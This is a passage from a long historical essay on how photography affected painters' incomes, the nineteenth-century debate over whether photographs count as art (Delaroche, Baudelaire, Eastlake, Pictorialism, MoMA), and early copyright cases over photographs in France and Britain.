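Jensen attributes the fall to a change among a small number of very rich collectors, mostly American or British. Sixty-three collectors each bought at least twenty paintings from Knoedler before 1900, but only three of them later turned from Goupil's kind of painting to Old Masters. The others grew old, died or found new interests, and most of the rich buyers who came after them cared little for living artists. The banker J. P. Morgan paid £100,000 for a Raphael in 1896 and the same for another in 1901. Benjamin Altman, who started with modern pictures, spent more than $5.7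 million on Old Masters between 1905 and his death in 1913. Dealers had reason to encourage these buyers, because an Old Master could bring a much larger profit. In 1922 John Quinn, one of the few Americans who collected new art, complained that the clients of galleries like Knoedler were "not educated up to Picasso".

Jensen's figures cannot rule out that the camera caused this change of taste, but nothing in the behaviour of the collectors he describes points to it. By the 1890s photographers had plates that responded better to colour, and printers could reproduce photographs cheaply. Yet collectors who gave up Bouguereau for Raphael or Holbein were still choosing lifelike paintings. Someone who thinks photography displaced realistic painting might answer that Old Masters were also rare and old, whereas new realistic pictures had little to offer except their realism.

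Photography may also have helped sales of Old Masters by making attributions easier to check. Jensen suggests that living artists did well before 1900 partly because Old Masters were a risky purchase. At the sale of the Demidov collection in Florence in 1880, the highest price, $42,000, went to a landscape attributed to the Dutch painter Hobbema that nobody can now identify. Photographs made it easier to compare pictures in different cities. Fawcett (1986), in *Graphic versus Photographic in the Nineteenth-Century Reproduction*, notes that Giovanni Morelli and other experts on attribution were using them by the 1870s. If that made rich buyers more confident, the camera indirectly cost living painters money by drawing buyers to Old Masters. This is conjecture, and there is evidence against it. The collection of the Chicago railway magnate Charles Yerkes still included a false Rembrandt, a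 false Dürer and a false Holbein when it was auctioned in 1910.

### What the high prices leave out

The figures come from two galleries and cover only the top of their trade. They also overstate what some painters received, because Goupil's contracts varied. Gérôme probably got nearly all of the 2.5 million francs that Goupil recorded as the purchase price of his pictures. Other painters got half of an agreed price, plus half of anything the gallery made above it.

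Most painters never came near Jensen's threshold, worth about £130. Arthur Tooth & Sons, a second-tier London dealer, bought 861 pictures in 1870 and 1871, mostly for less than £20 each. The firm bought directly from 91 painters and paid them an average of £115 each over the two years, though many must also have sold work elsewhere. Some of the painters in Tooth's stock books would probably have earned more by tinting photographs, since Lady Eastlake reported that studio colourists made a pound a day.

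The stock books also omit portraiture, the kind of oil painting most threatened by the camera, because portrait painters normally worked to order for the sitter and their pictures never passed through a gallery's stock. In 1863 the painter and photographer Henri Le Secq said that photography had harmed painting considerably and "has killed portraiture especially, once the livelihood of the artist". Meissonier's prices were rising sharply at the time. Le Secq's claim is compatible with that rise if the camera took sitters from ordinary portraitists while the new fortunes went to painters of soldiers and harems.

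Growing wealth makes it even harder to detect whether photography reduced painters' earnings. The American retailer A. T. Stewart, one of Goupil's customers, earned about two million dollars a year in the 1860s, so the price of a painting hardly mattered to him. Painters might have earned even more from such fortunes if there had been no cameras. Jensen points out that income inequality followed a U-shape over the same period, and calls the connection "curious but unprovable". To separate the effect of wealth from that of photography, one would compare painters who faced competition from the camera with painters who did not, where both sold to the same rich buyers. Dealers' records are unsuited to this comparison because they leave out commissioned portraits.

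*The End of the ‘Golden Age’*, a chapter in a 2014 history of the English art market, refers to an "unprecedented growth in the number of professional artists" in the Victorian period, which is hard to reconcile with large-scale displacement of painters by photography. Census totals would be only a rough check on this growth, because clerks recorded what people called themselves, and a drawing master, a colourist in a photographic studio and a painter who had sold nothing for years might all have given their occupation as artist. Even if the number of painters did grow, each may have had less work.

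### Prints, and the engravers who made them

Successful painters also earned money by selling the right to reproduce their pictures. A publisher bought this right, paid an engraver to copy the painting on to a metal plate, and sold the prints to people who could not afford the original. The animal painter Edwin Landseer made a fortune this way. Fawcett writes that Landseer worked mainly for the print trade and painted with reproduction in mind.

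The print business grew rapidly after 1839. Ernest Gambart, a London dealer, imported £20,000 worth of prints in 1845. By 1856 Goupil was spending £100,000 a year on the work of French engravers. One of the firm's great successes was a print after Paul Delaroche, the history painter who is supposed to have declared painting dead when he saw a daguerreotype. Louis Henriquel-Dupont spent six years engraving the plate.

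*The End of the 'Golden Age'* links the rise and fall of English painting in this period more closely to the mass-market print than to any other factor. Many painters never sold a reproduction right but benefited indirectly from the large sums publishers put into the art market.

The camera took about sixty years to destroy the engravers' trade. Early photographic plates recorded colours so badly that photographers who wanted a clear picture of a painting often photographed an engraving of it instead. The Alinari firm in Florence was still doing this for 365 of the paintings in its 1873 catalogue. Photographs also faded, and printers could not run them through a press. For a time the camera made engravers more productive, because they could photograph an image onto a woodblock and cut along its lines.

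Engravers and their supporters argued that a machine could copy but not interpret. In 1856 the critic Henri Delaborde wrote that an engraver had to both copy a painting and comment on it, and that the camera could not comment. This argument improved the engravers' standing. The Royal Academy in London had long refused to treat them as the equals of painters, but in 1855 it made the engraver Samuel Cousins a full member.

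Engravers lost customers to photography despite the personal touch they brought to reproducing paintings. In 1865 a writer in the *Gazette des Beaux-Arts* asked his readers whether, to study a painter's work, they would honestly choose the most beautiful engraving or a print by the first photographer they came across on a street corner. He thought everyone would take the photograph. People used to photographs expected a reproduction to be exact, and by that standard an engraver's personal touch was a fault. Some American wood-engravers accepted this standard, and in a magazine symposium of 1879–80 several said they tried to keep every trace of their personality out of their work.

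Meanwhile, photographers and printers were overcoming the camera's technical problems. Joseph Swan developed a practical permanent print in 1864. In 1873 Vincent van Gogh, who was working at Goupil's London branch, reported that it was selling about a hundred of the firm's photographs a day. In the 1880s photographers began to use plates that were more sensitive to green and yellow, and printers adopted the half-tone screen, which breaks a photograph into dots that a press can print. By 1900, engraving was almost extinct as a way of reproducing paintings, although the historian Georges Duplessis had predicted in 1880 that it would defeat photography even more easily than it had defeated lithography. In Fawcett's view, only the camera's technical shortcomings had kept engraving going for the previous fifty years.

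People who copied paintings in oils lasted longer, because they could offer colour. A magazine article of 1879 described the crowd of easels at the National Gallery in London and reported that most of the copyists made their living by copying. Ten or a dozen of them might be copying the same Reynolds at once.

Photography's effect on painters' own income from prints is less clear. Photographers were pirating Gambart's prints by 1859, and the 1862 copyright law was too weak to stop them. But the print trade also faced an influx of foreign prints in the 1850s that nearly satisfied British demand, and publishers kept looking for ways to cut costs and print larger editions. *The End of the 'Golden Age'* attributes the trade's downfall to its own expansion and dates the start of English painting's slow decline to the mid-1870s, a decade before cheap half-tones. Piracy probably made matters worse,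 but photographic printing seems to have played little part in starting the decline.

### Did the camera free painting from realism?

A more ambitious claim is that photography helped painters by freeing them from the need to make exact pictures, which allowed them to invent Impressionism and everything that followed. The claim appeals to people who hope that AI will have a similar effect.

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe, based the history in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) on two standard works, by Aaron Scharf and Naomi Rosenblum. In his account, painters such as John Everett Millais had achieved remarkable realism by the 1850s. Over the following decades, cameras became cheaper and easier to use, until realistic photographs were commonplace. Painters then had to ask what they could offer that a machine could not, which drove them towards abstraction. He thinks photography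 was probably "one of the major catalysts" of modern art.

His best evidence comes from painters. James McNeill Whistler wrote that if copying what one saw were enough to make an artist, "the king of artists would be the photographer". Edvard Munch said he had no fear of photography as long as nobody could use it in heaven or hell. Van Gogh, who had once sold photographs for a living, told his brother that a perfect reflection of reality, even in colour, would not be a picture, any more than a photograph was.

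These remarks show that painters thought about photography when they explained their aims, but not that they would have worked differently without it. An artist who already wanted to paint moods or visions could use the photograph as an example of what he was not trying to do. Whistler's point that an artist must do more than imitate would have made sense before 1839 to anyone who disliked slavish copying.

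In Hertzmann's account, photography also pushed painters in opposite directions. He suggests that the Impressionists took ideas from the imperfections of early photographs and that Marcel Duchamp learned from Étienne-Jules Marey's multiple exposures of moving bodies, while Whistler and Munch were moving away from photographs. Each claim may be true. But if both resemblance to photographs and difference from them count as signs of influence, almost any painting made after 1839 would confirm the theory. At least one contemporary, the French novelist and critic Jules de Goncourt, believed the reverse. He thought that realism in art burst out just when photographs were showing people how far art differed from the truth.

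Buyers paid more and more for realist paintings until the 1890s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the camera had made realism pointless. Because high finish was the best-paid style in Europe, painters who abandoned it in the 1870s did so against their financial interest. If photography led them to change style, it must have done so by affecting their ambitions and their idea of what art was for.

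The change in style has several other explanations, which can be combined. One concerns the print trade. According to *The End of the 'Golden Age'*, mass appeal, visible labour and scrupulous detail had shaped the look of many English pictures while publishers were paying for them, and these qualities became less important as the economics of prints changed. Photography could still have contributed, since photographers helped put engravers out of business, but it would have affected painters' incomes rather than their sense of purpose.

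Dealers also mattered, because an unpopular style had a better chance of surviving if someone was willing to keep a stock of it. The Goupil gallery bought paintings that would sell at once, quickly dropped artists whose work did not sell, and looked for other painters who could repeat a successful formula. Paul Durand-Ruel, who became the Impressionists' dealer, was willing to wait years for a painter's prices to rise.

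Painting outdoors also became easier. Metal paint tubes, which an American painter patented in 1841, let artists carry ready-to-use oil colours, and railways took them to places worth painting. Greenwald (2019), in *Modernization and rural imagery at the Paris Salon*, used data on more than 140,000 works shown in Paris during the nineteenth century to test how social and economic changes influenced art. Regular access to the countryside, mainly through artists' colonies and cheap trains from Paris, had the greatest demonstrable effect on how many landscapes and rural scenes painters produced. This result concerns subject matter rather than style, but it helps explain why so many French painters were in a position to experiment with outdoor light.

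Two American art historians questioned whether the features of modern painting that look photographic came from photographs. Peter Galassi argued in 1981 that landscape painters around 1800 were already making informal, oddly cropped studies of ordinary places, and that photographers inherited this way of seeing from them. Kirk Varnedoe found little abrupt cropping and few strange angles in the photographs that Degas and the Impressionists could have known, although people often trace these features of their paintings to snapshots.

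### Measuring painted clouds

Researchers can, in principle, measure whether painters moved away from a photographic look. In *A Machine Learning Paradigm for Studying Pictorial Realism* (2022), Zhang, Mansfield and colleagues tried to do this by studying the clouds in 363 paintings by John Constable and six other artists. The earliest of these artists, the French landscape painter Pierre-Henri de Valenciennes, died in 1819, and the last to die was Eugène Boudin, an older friend of Monet's, in 1898.

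The researchers first trained a neural network on photographs to recognise types of cloud. Two meteorologists labelled the clouds in the paintings, and the researchers checked how often the network's classifications matched those labels. They assumed that more lifelike clouds would produce more matches. Constable's paintings had the highest match rate, at about 85 per cent. His lead over Boudin was statistically significant at the fairly lenient level the researchers had chosen, but his lead over the other five painters was not.

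To test style, they trained another kind of network to separate the features each painter's skies shared with photographs of clouds from those that differed. They then calculated each painter's distance from photographs, with a lower number meaning a more photographic style.

| Painter | Lived | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Valenciennes | 1750–1819 | 1.163 |
| Lionel Constable | 1828–1887 | 1.188 |
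| John Constable | 1776–1837 | 1.191 |
| Frederick W. Watts | 1800–1870 | 1.210 |
| Boudin | 1824–1898 | 1.254 |
| Frederick Richard Lee | 1798–1879 | 1.298 |
| David Cox | 1783–1859 | 1.319 |

Zhang and colleagues noticed that paintings by Boudin, who had a reputation for naturalism, were less photographic than those by Valenciennes and Constable, who both died before photography became public. They raise the possibility that people prized a kind of photographic realism around 1800 but found it less realistic in paintings after the 1850s, when photographs were widespread. That would support the idea that the camera changed painters' aims.

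The study's table gives little support to the claim. Cox and Lee were the least photographic of the seven painters, and both had established habits long before 1839. Lionel Constable, who was four years younger than Boudin and grew up with photography, came second. That may be because he was imitating his father's style, but if so, his family influenced him more than the camera did. The differences between painters are also less certain than they look. The researchers estimated each painter's average from 126 random selections of five pictures, and they had only nine pictures by Cox, so they kept drawing the same few works. Valenciennes's position is the most useful result, because it fits Galassi's argument that painters had a photographic way of looking before photography was invented.

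Photography probably did affect how some painters thought about their work, as Whistler and Van Gogh suggest. The evidence that it caused the move away from realism is much weaker. Dealers, railways, paint tubes and a changing print trade also helped the painters who made that move.

### Who was paid, and whom museums remember

In Jensen's study, the high prices went mostly to painters other than Manet, the Impressionists and Picasso, the artists people usually have in mind when they say that painting flourished after the camera.

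Picasso's dealer, Daniel-Henry Kahnweiler, paid him 43,788 francs for everything he produced between October 1913 and June 1914. In ten separate sales, Goupil had received more than 45,000 francs for a single picture by Meissonier. The comparison is a little unfair to Picasso, because Kahnweiler was paying a dealer's price while Goupil's customers were paying retail, and because Picasso was only in his early thirties. He was not poor either, since Jensen reckons that 25,000 francs a year was a comfortable middle-class income. But the gap lasted for decades. Even in the 1950s, when Picasso was in his seventies and world-famous, Knoedler sold his pictures for an average of $24,504. Meissonier's average price in the 1880s was equivalent to $27,151 in 1950s money.

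Giovanni Boldini and Édouard Manet are a closer comparison, because they were selling in the same city in the same years. Boldini was an Italian newcomer who had not yet shown at the Salon or attracted the critics' notice. In 1872 and 1873 he sold Goupil 57,950 francs' worth of very small paintings. Rich foreigners helped push up his prices. A. T. Stewart paid 17,500 francs for a typical Boldini, at least 10,000 francs more than the going rate, and made a similar purchase a year later.

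In 1872, when Manet had been famous, or notorious, for nearly a decade, he listed what he thought his pictures were worth, with *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe* at 25,000 francs and *Olympia* at 20,000. The most anyone is known to have paid him for a painting by then was 1,500. At the end of that year Durand-Ruel bought many of his most important large canvases of the 1860s for 51,000 francs in total. Durand-Ruel never made another major purchase from Manet, who sold little for the rest of his life.

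Manet died in 1883. An auction the following year of more than forty of his paintings, along with pastels and drawings, raised about 100,000 francs. A sale of far fewer paintings by Mariano Fortuny, a Spaniard favoured by the same rich foreigners who bought from Goupil, had raised over 800,000 francs nearly ten years earlier. Manet's prices began to climb only about five years after his death, when foreign collectors took an interest. In 1890 Monet organised a subscription to buy *Olympia* for the French nation, and Manet's family received the 20,000 francs he had asked for in 1872. During the 1890s Durand-Ruel bought back almost all the Manets he had once owned and resold many of them, mostly to foreigners, at an enormous profit.

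## The dispute over whether photographs were art, 1839 to 1940

Critics argued over whether a photograph could be art. The best-known remark from that argument is "From today, painting is dead!" Histories of photography usually attribute it to Paul Delaroche, one of the most popular history painters in France, on seeing his first daguerreotype in 1839, though he probably never said it.

### The saying attributed to Delaroche

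The earliest known source for Delaroche's declaration that painting was dead is a book on the marvels of photography that Gaston Tissandier published in 1874, thirty-five years after Delaroche supposedly said it and eighteen years after he died. In Tissandier's version, Delaroche snatches a plate from Daguerre's hands and shows it to everyone, crying that painting is dead from that day. The historian Helmut Gernsheim retold the story in 1955 and described Delaroche as hysterical. The cultural historian Stephen Bann, who had already written a book on Delaroche, calls the quotation apocryphal in *Photographie et reproduction gravée* (2001) and discusses the episode at greater length in *Parallel Lines*, published the same year. Emily Doucet cites *Parallel Lines* in "nothing new under the sun" and describes the line as close to a myth that expresses the anxiety people assume photography caused.

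Bann relies mostly on records from 1839. Tissandier set his scene in August, but Delaroche had seen daguerreotypes by 7 January, when the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot told the Academy of Sciences that the two of them had viewed Daguerre's pictures together. A newspaper soon reported that Delaroche shared the academicians' admiration and thought artists could learn from the pictures how light is distributed. Delaroche also wrote a note for Arago to use in his campaign for the process. Newhall (1990), in *Eighteen Thirty-Nine*, quotes the note as evidence against the legend. In it, Delaroche called the discovery "an immense service rendered to art" and said that even the most skilful painters would study its results.

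Prosper Lafaye painted Delaroche and Delaroche's father-in-law, Horace Vernet, explaining the daguerreotype to guests at a Paris soirée, probably in late January 1839. Around 1878 he made a watercolour of the same scene, with a long caption. He included Tissandier's name in the caption, but he has Delaroche speak only in favour of the invention.

Farkas, in *Mostantól a festészet halott*, objects that a lack of sources does not prove Delaroche never said the words, and suggests that the idea was circulating at the time. The objection is fair, since Delaroche could have praised the invention in an official note and been gloomier among friends. Bann himself allows that Delaroche may have been trying to calm fears he thought reasonable. But one report from 1874 is poor evidence against several from 1839, and Delaroche went on to finish an enormous mural of the great artists of history for the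 École des Beaux-Arts.

Delaroche's one prediction about jobs was too optimistic, although legend portrays him as an expert who panicked about his own profession. In a passage that Arago left out of his speech, Delaroche wrote that engravers had nothing to fear, because they would use their own art to reproduce daguerreotypes. Photographic printing eventually destroyed their trade.

### Baudelaire and the machine that copies

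Melara writes in *Photography and Other Menaces to Nineteenth-Century French Literary and Artistic Traditions* that the popularity of photography forced French critics to defend a definition of art that either excluded or included it. Some held that a machine could not make art, some thought photography could be useful to art without being art, and many held both views. Others thought photography could be an art in its own right.

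The poet Charles Baudelaire argued in his review of the 1859 Salon that a camera could not make art, however well it copied nature. He believed that art came from the imagination, and that a painter who painted what he saw instead of what he dreamed was already in decline. He thought it idiotic to believe that art is the exact reproduction of nature, a view he attributed to the French public. If that were true, he reasoned, an industry that reproduced nature exactly would be the perfect art.

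This argument applies to any machine that copies what is in front of it, not just the cameras of 1859. Sharper lenses or natural colour would only have made the camera better at something Baudelaire did not consider art. But the argument does not cover people who use such a machine to show things they have invented. Photographers in the 1850s were already dressing up models and posing them in imaginary scenes. Baudelaire knew of such pictures and found them ridiculous. Many of them were, but that did not mean nobody could make a better one.

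He also worried about the public. The art-history notes *Pictorialism and Late Victorian Photography* quote his complaint that society had rushed, "Narcissus to a man", to gloat over its image on a scrap of metal. He called photography a refuge for failed and lazy painters. He warned that if people let it take over some of art's functions, it would soon supplant or corrupt art altogether, because the masses were its natural ally.

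Baudelaire's remark about failed painters depended on who was opening studios at the time. His warning about corruption is more general, and it gets stronger as the machine improves, because a better machine attracts a bigger public. The high prices paid for living painters' work up to the 1890s do not refute the warning, because it was about quality, which sales figures cannot measure. Much of that money also went to minutely finished, lifelike pictures, and Baudelaire could have taken their success as proof that the public now wanted paintings to resemble photographs.

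### Eastlake's two kinds of objection

Lady Eastlake knew photographers well. Her husband, the painter Sir Charles Eastlake, chaired the Photographic Society in London for its first two years. Her 1857 essay is fairer to photography than Baudelaire's review, but it mixes two kinds of objection that should be considered separately.

Many of Eastlake's complaints were about faults in the plates of the 1850s. They distorted colours, lost the faint reflected lights that make a face look round, and made anything smooth or shiny too bright. In a portrait, every button was sharp but the face was less finished than the clothes, whereas she held that "the most important part of a picture should be best done". She therefore thought photography had become worse as art while it improved as science. The small, blurred heads of the 1840s had reminded her of Rembrandt, unlike the detailed portraits that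 replaced them.

These objections did not last, although Eastlake expected them to. She believed that, apart from colour, "no great improvement can be further expected", but within thirty years photographers had plates that recorded colours in a truer balance of light and dark. Some of her complaints were also a matter of taste. In describing Arago's speech, she herself reported that Delaroche had found that the extremely fine detail of the first daguerreotypes did not disturb the general effect at all.

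Her other objection was that art depends on free will, whereas the camera could offer only "the obedience of the machine". An artist selects and rejects, she wrote, and the finished picture bears the features of both the artist's mind and nature. Improvements in chemistry would not answer this objection, which would apply to any machine that only obeys.

It assumes, however, that the machine does all the work. A photographer decides where to stand, when to expose the plate, how to light the subject and what to bring into focus. Eastlake's own essay describes how Sir William Newton, a miniature painter, scandalised the Photographic Society by suggesting that pictures slightly out of focus might be more beautiful as art, even if they were worse as chemistry. She warmly agreed with him, but someone who blurs a picture on purpose is selecting and rejecting, which was her test of an artist. She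 also noticed that the slower paper process gave better studies of Alpine rock than collodion did, so the choice of process mattered too.

Once we grant that photographers make choices, the remaining objection is about how many they make. A painter decides on every patch of the canvas, whereas a photographer makes a few decisions and accepts whatever follows from them. Argument can't easily settle whether a few decisions are enough for art, and people who looked at the same photographs continued to disagree.

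### A servant, or an art in its own right

Baudelaire and Eastlake agreed on the role photography should have. Baudelaire wanted it to be the humble servant of the sciences and arts, like printing or shorthand, which had neither created literature nor replaced it. He thought it could fill travellers' albums, help naturalists and astronomers, and record crumbling ruins before they were lost.

Eastlake made the same case more generously. She described photography as a new form of communication, "neither letter, message, nor picture". A photograph of a child might render the face badly, but it preserved the shoes the child wore and the toy the child would not put down. A view of a city recorded the words on a playbill that would be gone the next day. She gave photographs a value of their own without calling them art, and her description fits most photographs ever taken.

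Elizabeth Eastlake wrote that nine-tenths of photographic portraits were maps of faces, which leaves a tenth unexplained. A photograph could also be both a record and a work of art. In 1851 the French government sent five photographers to survey the country's historic buildings. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Rise of Paper Photography in 1850s France* explains that official photographs of this kind, such as those of the walls of Carcassonne, informed officials about repairs, and that people also exhibited them, wrote about them and appreciated them as art. Baudelaire's comparison of photography with printing has a similar weakness, because a printer sets words that someone else has already put in order, while the photographer at Carcassonne had to compose the view by choosing where to put the tripod.

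The French photographers of the 1850s were the best argument for the third position. Many had trained as painters, including several of Delaroche's pupils. They adjusted their chemical recipes as a cook would, so each photographer's prints had a characteristic colour, tonal range and sharpness. If viewers can tell two photographers apart by their prints, the machine has not done everything. Painters sometimes acknowledged this. Gustave Le Gray photographed a picture by Ary Scheffer in about 1851, and a surviving print carries both Le Gray's stamp and Scheffer's signature. Engravings traditionally named the painter on the left and the engraver on the right, so the photographer had taken the engraver's place as a credited interpreter.

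The argument from individual recipes also depended on the technology of its time. In the 1860s manufacturers standardised photographic materials, and prints began to lose their handmade character. Better and cheaper equipment had weakened this argument for photography as well as several arguments against it. Defenders then had to rely on the choices photographers still made themselves, such as subject, moment and viewpoint.

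### A side entrance in Paris and a class of its own in London

Parisians first saw photographs mainly in the windows of print sellers and studios. The French photographic society began holding its own exhibitions in 1855, partly to get its members' work away from commercial and industrial displays, according to the thesis *Les expositions de photographie à Paris sous le Second Empire*. In 1859 a group that included Le Gray and the painter Eugène Delacroix won photographers a place beside the Salon, but visitors had to use a separate entrance, according to Luminous-Lint. The photographer and caricaturist Nadar drew a palette arm in arm with a camera, with a caption saying that painting was at last offering photography a tiny place at the exhibition.

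In London the dispute was over how exhibitions should classify photographs. The organisers of the Great Exhibition of 1851 put them with philosophical instruments, meaning scientific apparatus. EdinPhoto's *Comments by Alfred H Wall on The Great Exhibition* records that Wall, a writer, was indignant when the Gazette announced the arrangements for the 1862 international exhibition and he found "our new beautiful art" classed with agricultural instruments and ships' tackle. Photographers were given their own class, number XIV, but it stayed in the machinery section, apart from the fine arts.

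The *Catalogue of Photographs Exhibited in Class XIV* (1862) shows how mixed the display was. The first exhibit was an enlarged copy of a map, and the second was a group of pictures by O. G. Rejlander, with titles such as *Absence of Mind* and *Madonna a la Sassaferato*. The brains of a chimpanzee appeared a little further on. The preface is almost entirely about chemical processes, and mentions in passing that the exhibition had very few examples of the process behind "the cheap portraits, so common now-a-days".

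The catalogue carried advertisements for cheap portraits made by a different process. Edwin Sutton of Regent Street sold twenty carte de visite portraits for a guinea, or about a shilling each. He also sold a "Guinea Miniature", coloured from a carte de visite, for lockets and brooches. Sutton exhibited too, so the photographers who wanted recognition as artists were sometimes the same ones who had taken over the miniaturists' customers.

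### Pictorialism, and Emerson's change of mind

From the 1880s to the First World War, the campaign to have photography recognized as art was called Pictorialism. Pictorialists wanted a photograph to have the mood and composition of a picture and to show its maker's hand. Many used soft focus, which had been controversial when Newton proposed it. Some printed with pigments that they could brush or wash away while the print was wet.

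The English photographer Peter Henry Emerson disapproved of that sort of handwork. In *Naturalistic Photography* (1889) he argued that a photographer could make art by following human vision, with the main subject fairly sharp and everything else a little softer. He thought the photographer could also control the relation of light to dark tones during development. Then the researchers Ferdinand Hurter and Vero Driffield published measurements of how plates respond to light, which convinced him that he had much less control over tone than he had supposed. He took back his claim in a pamphlet, *The Death of Naturalistic Photography*. He kept taking photographs but no longer believed they were art.

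Emerson had reached Eastlake's conclusion through an experiment. Unlike most people in the dispute, he had said what evidence would change his mind, and he changed it when the evidence came. But his standard was demanding, because it required a painter's control over each tone. Hurter and Driffield had shown nothing about a photographer's freedom to wait for different weather or walk to the other side of the river, and those choices decide most of what is in a landscape photograph.

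The Pictorialists who reworked their prints by hand made pictures that plainly showed free will. But if a photograph became art through brushwork, then the camera's part in it was not art, and Baudelaire had been right about the camera.

They also looked to painters for approval. A "First Exhibition of Photographic Art" opened at a fashionable Paris gallery in January 1894. According to PhotoSeed's *Portfolio Cover*, the ten jurors were a government inspector of fine arts, five painters, a sculptor, an art critic and only two photographers. The rules excluded any work without "real artistic character", however good the technique.

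Alfred Stieglitz did the most to promote photography as art in the United States. He founded a group, the Photo-Secession, in 1902 and opened a gallery in New York in 1905, where he showed photographs and soon also new European painting and sculpture. In 1910 an art museum in Buffalo gave the group a large exhibition and bought some of the prints. Stieglitz later turned against painterly effects and argued for sharp, unmanipulated photographs. He then claimed that a photograph could be art because of what a camera does, a stronger claim than the Pictorialists had made and a more direct answer to Baudelaire.

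### The museum and the portrait trade

The Museum of Modern Art in New York opened in 1929. It first exhibited photographs in 1932 and acquired its first ones in 1933, according to MoMA's *Museum of Modern Art Activities in the Field of Photography* (1959). On 30 December 1940 it announced a photography department, with the museum's librarian, Beaumont Newhall, as curator. The foreword to Galassi's *Two Stories* describes this as the first curatorial department for photography in any art museum. The museum already had a film library, although film was some fifty years younger than photography. In MoMA's *Museum of Modern Art Establishes New Department of Photography* (1940), the director, Alfred Barr, called photography "one of the most vigorous and popular arts of our time".

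The first exhibition, *Sixty Photographs*, included a picture by Stieglitz of the hands of his wife, the painter Georgia O'Keeffe. He had needed coaxing to allow even that one, according to The New York Sun's *Stieglitz Was Against It*. The organisers left out colour, commercial, scientific and advertising photographs. They included Mathew Brady, who had run fashionable portrait studios, but excluded most of what photographers did for a living.

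Newhall wrote in the catalogue that taking pictures had become a "universal hobby", and MoMA quotes his fear that the very ease of the medium might have submerged its quality. Baudelaire had used the flood of easily made pictures as a reason to keep photography out of art, but Newhall saw it as a reason to have a department, with a curator who would pick out the good ones.

Recognition came much later than commercial success:

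| Period | Portrait trade | Art institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 51 photographers in the English and Welsh census | Photographs shown with scientific instruments in London |
| 1857–1859 | 147 photographers in the London directory; street portraits for a shilling | A separate entrance beside the Paris Salon |
| 1861–1862 | Nearly 3,000 photographers, by Jay's count; twenty portraits for a guinea | A class of their own in London, in the machinery section |
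| Mid-1860s | At least 42 studios in Regent Street | The South Kensington Museum buys prints by Julia Margaret Cameron |
| 1910 | | An exhibition and purchases in Buffalo |
| 1940 | | A department at the Museum of Modern Art |

Photographers had a thriving portrait business within twenty years of 1839, while the museum department of photography was founded just over a hundred years after that date. When photography was accepted as art depends on what counts as acceptance. Some critics admired French photographs as art in the 1850s, and the South Kensington purchase came twenty-six years after Daguerre's process became public. But a few admirers and purchases did not amount to general agreement, and the cheap portrait trade was already well under way in the 1850s.

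Miniaturists could lose their customers long before critics settled whether photographs were art, because most sitters were not buying art. Eastlake wrote that portraits were facts wanted by people who "know and care nothing about their value as works of art". A family choosing between a miniature and a photograph compared the likeness, the price and the time it took. Even if every critic in London had agreed with Baudelaire, the photograph would still have cost a fraction as much. Artistic status did matter to some photographers, since it could help them win commissions and, as courts would soon decide, legal protection against copying.

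Eastlake lost sight of this when she wrote about the best miniature painters. She had heard that their studios were emptier, but thought that "the desertion can be but temporary". She argued that English miniature painting had never been better, and that the more ground machines occupied, the higher an intelligent artist's work would stand. She may have been right about the quality of the work, but the customers did not come back, and eight years later the Director of the South Kensington Museum wrote about the art's sudden collapse.

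## Courts on machine-made pictures, 1862 to 2026

Critics could disagree about photography for a century, but judges had to reach a verdict once photographers began suing people for copying their pictures. In the best-known French case, the Paris studio Mayer and Pierson accused two men of counterfeiting the carte de visite portraits it sold of the Italian statesman Cavour and the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston. A rival photographer named Betbeder had copied the Cavour portrait and altered some of the accessories, and a dealer named Schwabé had sold unaltered copies of the Palmerston. The studio relied on a 1793 law that protected literature, engravings and any other "production of the mind or of genius" in the fine arts.

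### The portraits of Cavour and Palmerston

Mayer and Pierson lost at first, in a ruling of 9 January 1862 that Santini de Riols printed in *La photographie devant les tribunaux* (1898), a handbook of case law for photographers. The judges held that photography "does not invent or create". It took practice and skill, but so did making plaster casts, which earlier courts had refused to protect. One was Napoleon's death mask, according to Rideau's *Nineteenth Century Controversies Relating to the Protection of Artistic Property in France*. The judges added that when Daguerre sold his secret to the state, he gave the public both the process and everything people made with it. Mayer and Pierson could still ask a civil court for damages, but copying a photograph was not counterfeiting.

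The appeal court reversed this on 10 April. It said that a photograph could be, to some degree, the product of its maker's thought, taste and intelligence, but not that every photograph was art. A landscape photographer chose the viewpoint and the play of light and shade, and a portraitist also arranged the pose, costume and accessories. These choices gave the picture the imprint of the photographer's personality. The fact that Daguerre's process belonged to everyone did not make the pictures public property.

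Betbeder and Schwabé, who had pirated photographs, took the case to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court. Their lawyer, Hérold, read out a declaration signed by Ingres, Flandrin and other eminent artists. It called photography a series of purely manual operations, whose results could in no circumstances be compared with works born of intelligence and the study of art. Henriquel-Dupont, who also signed, had spent six years engraving a single plate after Delaroche and had good reason to dislike photography. A victory for the side the artists supported would have made photographs easier to copy and probably cheaper, which is unlikely to have helped portrait painters.

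Hérold also argued, more persuasively, that every photographer chooses a pose, a viewpoint and lighting, so if those choices make a work of art, the law must protect every photograph, including the worst. If only good choices count, judges have to grade pictures for quality, which the law of 1793 did not require.

Rendu, who represented Mayer and Pierson, answered that machines produce uniform work, whereas human work varies. He argued that different photographers using the same apparatus made very different portraits of the same person, so the differences had to come from the photographers. He also pointed out that some of the artists who had signed the declaration had painted portraits from his clients' photographs.

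The court dismissed the appeal on 28 November 1862 without resolving Hérold's dilemma. The judges said that because the 1793 law did not define art, lower courts could decide as a matter of fact whether a particular picture qualified. In January 1864 they let stand a broader ruling that photographs were drawings and that the law protected them as such. By 1898 Santini de Riols considered the question settled in photography's favour.

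Another French case distinguished the person who composed a photograph from the people who worked the camera. The painter Adolphe Yvon needed a photograph of Napoleon III for a painting of the battle of Solferino. He chose the pose and costume himself, and the Bisson brothers took the photograph. Placet, who had bought their business, later claimed the sole right to sell reproductions. The court ruled that the artistic property was Yvon's, because he alone had composed the photograph and the brothers had only worked for him as hired photographers.

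### From Parliament to Oscar Wilde

British legislators gave photographers copyright in the same year, for a more practical reason. When the Commons debated a bill to protect paintings, drawings and photographs, a Mr Lewis objected that photography was "not a fine art, but a mechanical process". The Solicitor General, Roundell Palmer, partly agreed, according to Deazley's *Commentary on Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862* (2008). But photographers had spent a great deal of time and money travelling to the Crimea, Syria and Egypt, and Palmer thought it unjust that other people could copy their pictures as soon as they got home. His argument rests on labour and expense, so it applies whether or not photographs are art.

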